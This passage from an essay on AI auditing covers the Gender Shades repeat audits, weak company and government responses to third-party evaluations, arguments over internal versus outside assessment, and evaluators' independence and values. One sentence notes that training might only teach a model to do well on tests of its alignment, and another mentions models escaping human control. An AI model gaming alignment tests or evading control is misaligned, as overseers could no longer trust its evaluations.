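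Nobody had hired the researchers, and they named the companies. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 on newer versions of the companies' programs. They also tested programs from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not covered.

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades*? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate for darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
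|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal. Amazon and Kairos had error rates similar to those the named companies had a year earlier, which suggests that the improvement did not simply reflect progress across the industry. But this was not an experiment, and nobody had measured Amazon's and Kairos's programs in 2017, so they might have improved too, from a worse starting point. Five companies are also too few to rule out that other differences between them explain the result.

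Buolamwini had an interest in showing that the original audit had worked. That interest is less worrying than it would be with a vaguer measure, because a program's output either matched the label on the photograph or did not.

IBM's result shows why an outside repeat test is useful. When *Gender Shades* came out, IBM announced that its new version had an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women in the company's own test. Raji and Buolamwini found 17.0%. IBM had used different photographs, so the gap does not show that the company was dishonest, but a customer who relied on IBM's figure would have expected a much more accurate product than the outside test found.

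Lowering the error rates solved only the problem the researchers had measured. It did not settle whether the police should use face-analysis software, or whether a program should guess anyone's gender at all.

### When nothing follows from a finding

*Gender Shades* is famous partly because companies responded to it, so it is a poor guide to what usually happens after an audit. *AI Auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability* (2024), by Birhane, Steed and colleagues, examined audits by academics, journalists, regulators, campaigners, law firms and consultancies. It found that only some led to the hoped-for accountability, and linked their success to how auditors designed the work and to the institutions around them.

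More recent figures for frontier AI are discouraging. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Its researchers identified 179 findings that met their criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no public record of the company both crediting the finding and responding with a specific and proportionate measure, such as a new safeguard.

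This does not show that companies ignored 154 serious risks, because they may have fixed some quietly or announced a fix without mentioning who found the problem. The study would have counted both as no response. A quiet fix may protect users as well as a public one, but it does much less for accountability because outsiders cannot tell whether the company has fixed the problem.

Governments also did little. The study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings it could trace, and only one case involved binding action.

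An assessor can criticize a company frankly and still change little. In 2018, under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit led by Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and the lawyer Megan Cacace. Their 89-page final report, published in July 2020, called some of the company's decisions about posts by President Trump "significant setbacks for civil rights". The campaigner Rashad Robinson said that without action by Facebook, the recommendations were "a road map without a vehicle". Sheryl Sandberg, Facebook's chief operating officer, said the company would adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them.

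The German Marshall Fund concludes that the auditors showed the necessary independence, but that nothing obliged Facebook to act. In Bovens's terms, Facebook gave an account and the auditors passed judgement, but the only likely consequence was embarrassment, which Facebook could withstand.

Audit tools are also concentrated on the middle of this process. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) catalogued 390 tools for AI audits and interviewed 35 practitioners. They classed 194 tools as helping auditors choose or manage standards and 126 as helping them analyse performance. Only 14 helped people organise a response to harm an audit had found, and two helped auditors communicate their results. An auditor can therefore easily find software to calculate the ranking tool's selection rates, but will find few tools for reaching the applicants it rejected.

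Even a forum with legal authority can fail if someone else holds the evidence. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes how Michigan's Office of the Auditor General asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system. The agency depended on an outside developer to answer such requests and did not provide complete and credible data in time, which hampered later audits. An employer that buys the ranking tool could have the same problem if a regulator asks how it works.

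The Belfer Center recommends formal procedures for companies' responses, like those in industries such as food and transport. Under the more detailed procedure in *Key Institutional Considerations*, the company would have to correct each important fault or explain why it disagreed. The assessor would then test the correction and check that it had not caused new problems, and any unresolved dispute would stay on the record. The assessor would not decide whether the company could sell the product, but regulators, courts, insurers and buyers could use her findings as evidence for their own decisions.

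### The case for relying on internal assessment

Since outside assessments often change nothing, a government might do better to rely on companies' own assessments. BSA opposes making outside audits compulsory before there are international standards to audit against. In 2024 it said that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, enough qualified people, and a supervisor comparable to the board that inspects American financial auditors. It also noted that NTIA had found internal evaluations "more mature and robust" than independent ones at the time.

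BSA's other objections would apply even if good standards existed. Auditors need confidential material, sometimes including personal data about a company's customers, and every transfer creates an opportunity for theft. Small companies can assess a product with their existing staff but may struggle to pay for an audit. Employees already understand the system. If a regulator suspects a problem, it can demand the company's internal assessments.

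The objection about standards has weakened since BSA made it. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization published requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, and California will register AI auditors. The history of financial auditing also suggests that waiting for standards before requiring audits may not work. The German Marshall Fund notes that when England first required company audits in the mid-19th century, auditors had no organised profession, uniform standards or established qualifications. These developed later, partly because the law created a demand for audits.

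But that took decades, and American law did not require audited accounts from public companies until after the crash of 1929. New York City's hiring law shows that an early mandate can produce few audits, and those of limited value. For some risks, there is still nothing precise to require. Cotra, for example, notes that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught a model to do well on tests of its alignment. It seems reasonable to require outside checks where a clear measure exists, such as selection rates, and to ask companies for evidence instead of a certificate where none exists.

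Technical safeguards and secure premises partly answer the objection about secrecy. *Key Institutional Considerations* also proposes giving different readers different versions of a report. The company and the supervising body would see everything, an employer would see the results for its own use of the tool, and the public would see a short statement. This would protect trade secrets, but rejected applicants would see only the public statement.

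The same paper proposes reducing the cost by requiring independent assessment only where the risk justifies it. If a company uses one model to screen job applicants and draft emails, for example, only the screening might need an independent assessment. Fees on a sliding scale would help small companies.

A more basic weakness of BSA's suggestion that regulators can ask for internal assessments is that it works only when a regulator already suspects something, and the ranking firm's staff had found their tool fair. Such requests also make companies more reluctant to put bad findings in writing. The German Marshall Fund mentions a proposal by Erwan Le Merrer and colleagues to protect companies from liability for what their internal audits reveal. That would encourage companies to look harder for problems, but depending on how lawmakers wrote the protection, it might prevent an applicant who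 had suffered discrimination from using the best evidence of it.

Some critics of the industry also distrust audits, for the opposite reason. NTIA quotes a document in which the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC warn that rules relying mainly on audits tend to strengthen the largest companies and hinder regulators. They consider internal audits and audits by paid contractors especially weak. Ojewale and colleagues worry that internal audits may rule out drastic remedies, such as abandoning a system. Amazon's decision to scrap its hiring algorithm shows that this does not always happen.

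Much of the disagreement is about what accountability is for. Bovens distinguishes three ways to judge an accountability arrangement, by whether it helps the actor improve (the learning perspective), prevents abuses of power (the constitutional perspective), or gives the public some control (the democratic perspective). Internal assessment can do very well on learning, because the people who find a fault can also fix it. It does poorly on the other two, because the company remains the judge of its own conduct. Bovens was writing about public bodies, and a private firm may not owe everyone an explanation, but it is hard to argue that the ranking firm owes none to the people whose applications it scores.

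### Whose values supply the criteria?

An assessor with no ties to a company still has to decide what counts as a fault, and independence does not guarantee that the assessor will choose the right question. The university team chose to examine how the ranking tool treated older applicants. An equally independent team might have examined how it treated disabled applicants, or asked whether software should rank people at all.

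In 2026 this became a political dispute. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to both the effective altruism movement and the companies they would be checking. Supporters of effective altruism try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and many give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe. The movement's donors have funded many of the organisations that evaluate frontier models. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluation groups were too close to the leading companies.

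One complaint was that the husband of an outside investigator of the attack on Hugging Face, Paul Christiano, had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. The timing matters, but a reasonable outsider might also want to know when the appointment was first discussed. METR also noted that it refuses funding from frontier companies. AI companies and safety officials replied that the field is small and that former insiders are well suited to the work.

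Bak-Coleman is concerned less about particular people than about a pattern in which wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. He asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with BP and Shell as the companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". He also cites METR's own version of the reasonable-outsider test, which is whether such a person would trust the assessment materially less. Many people would probably trust evaluators less in the oil example. That does not show that METR's findings are wrong, but accountability depends partly on whether the public has good reason to accept them.

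The complaints about money and about beliefs concern opposite biases. An evaluator with friends and funders in the industry might be too lenient with it, while one who expects a catastrophe might be too ready to see signs of one. These biases would not necessarily cancel out, because the same person could exaggerate the danger of a model escaping human control and take too little interest in whether it discriminates against job applicants.

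A shared outlook probably most affects which questions evaluators ask. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites the same authors' concern that evaluators and company staff share so many social ties and ideas that the field risks becoming a "monoculture".

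The kind of assessment can influence the law. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, on roughly the scale used in the Illinois act. Under such a law, an evaluator completely free of Anthropic's influence could still have no reason to examine a hiring tool. The people who wrote the paper also have an interest in how the law defines the task, since some of them work on everyday harms.

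Having strong beliefs about AI should not disqualify an assessor. People who take catastrophic risks seriously have done much of the work on how to detect them, just as civil rights campaigners have on discrimination. Replacing them would not solve the problem, because other assessors also have interests and opinions. Curi reports that Elon Musk suggested having American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. The companies would be independent of one another, but each would have a commercial reason to find fault with a rival.

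The AI Evaluator Forum's condition that each company admit several evaluators would help readers see which conclusions depend on an evaluator's outlook, but only if the evaluators' outlooks differ. Organisations with the same donors and the same worries could agree with one another and all miss the same problem.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes separating the people who set the criteria from those who apply them. Lawmakers would decide which risks and uses need independent assessment, and standards bodies would decide what assessors should measure and how. Assessors would apply these criteria and could not decide for themselves which risks deserved regulation. For the ranking tool, a legislature might require a check for age bias, and a standards body might define the measure. The assessor would then calculate the result, regardless of her opinion of hiring software.

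This makes the choice of values public and gives voters someone to blame for it. It does not make the choice neutral, because companies can lobby legislatures and send their engineers to standards committees. It also does not remove the assessor's judgement, or the unconscious bias that can come with it. *Key Institutional Considerations* therefore recommends that assessors state their value judgements openly and keep a record linking each finding to the evidence.

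Separating the two roles makes most sense for assessments that the law requires, because a company that must submit to an assessor is entitled to know the rules in advance. Researchers who work uninvited should not face the same restriction. Buolamwini and Gebru compared error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men without any legislature telling them to. If they had waited for an official criterion, the companies whose systems they tested would have had less reason to fix the problem when they did.
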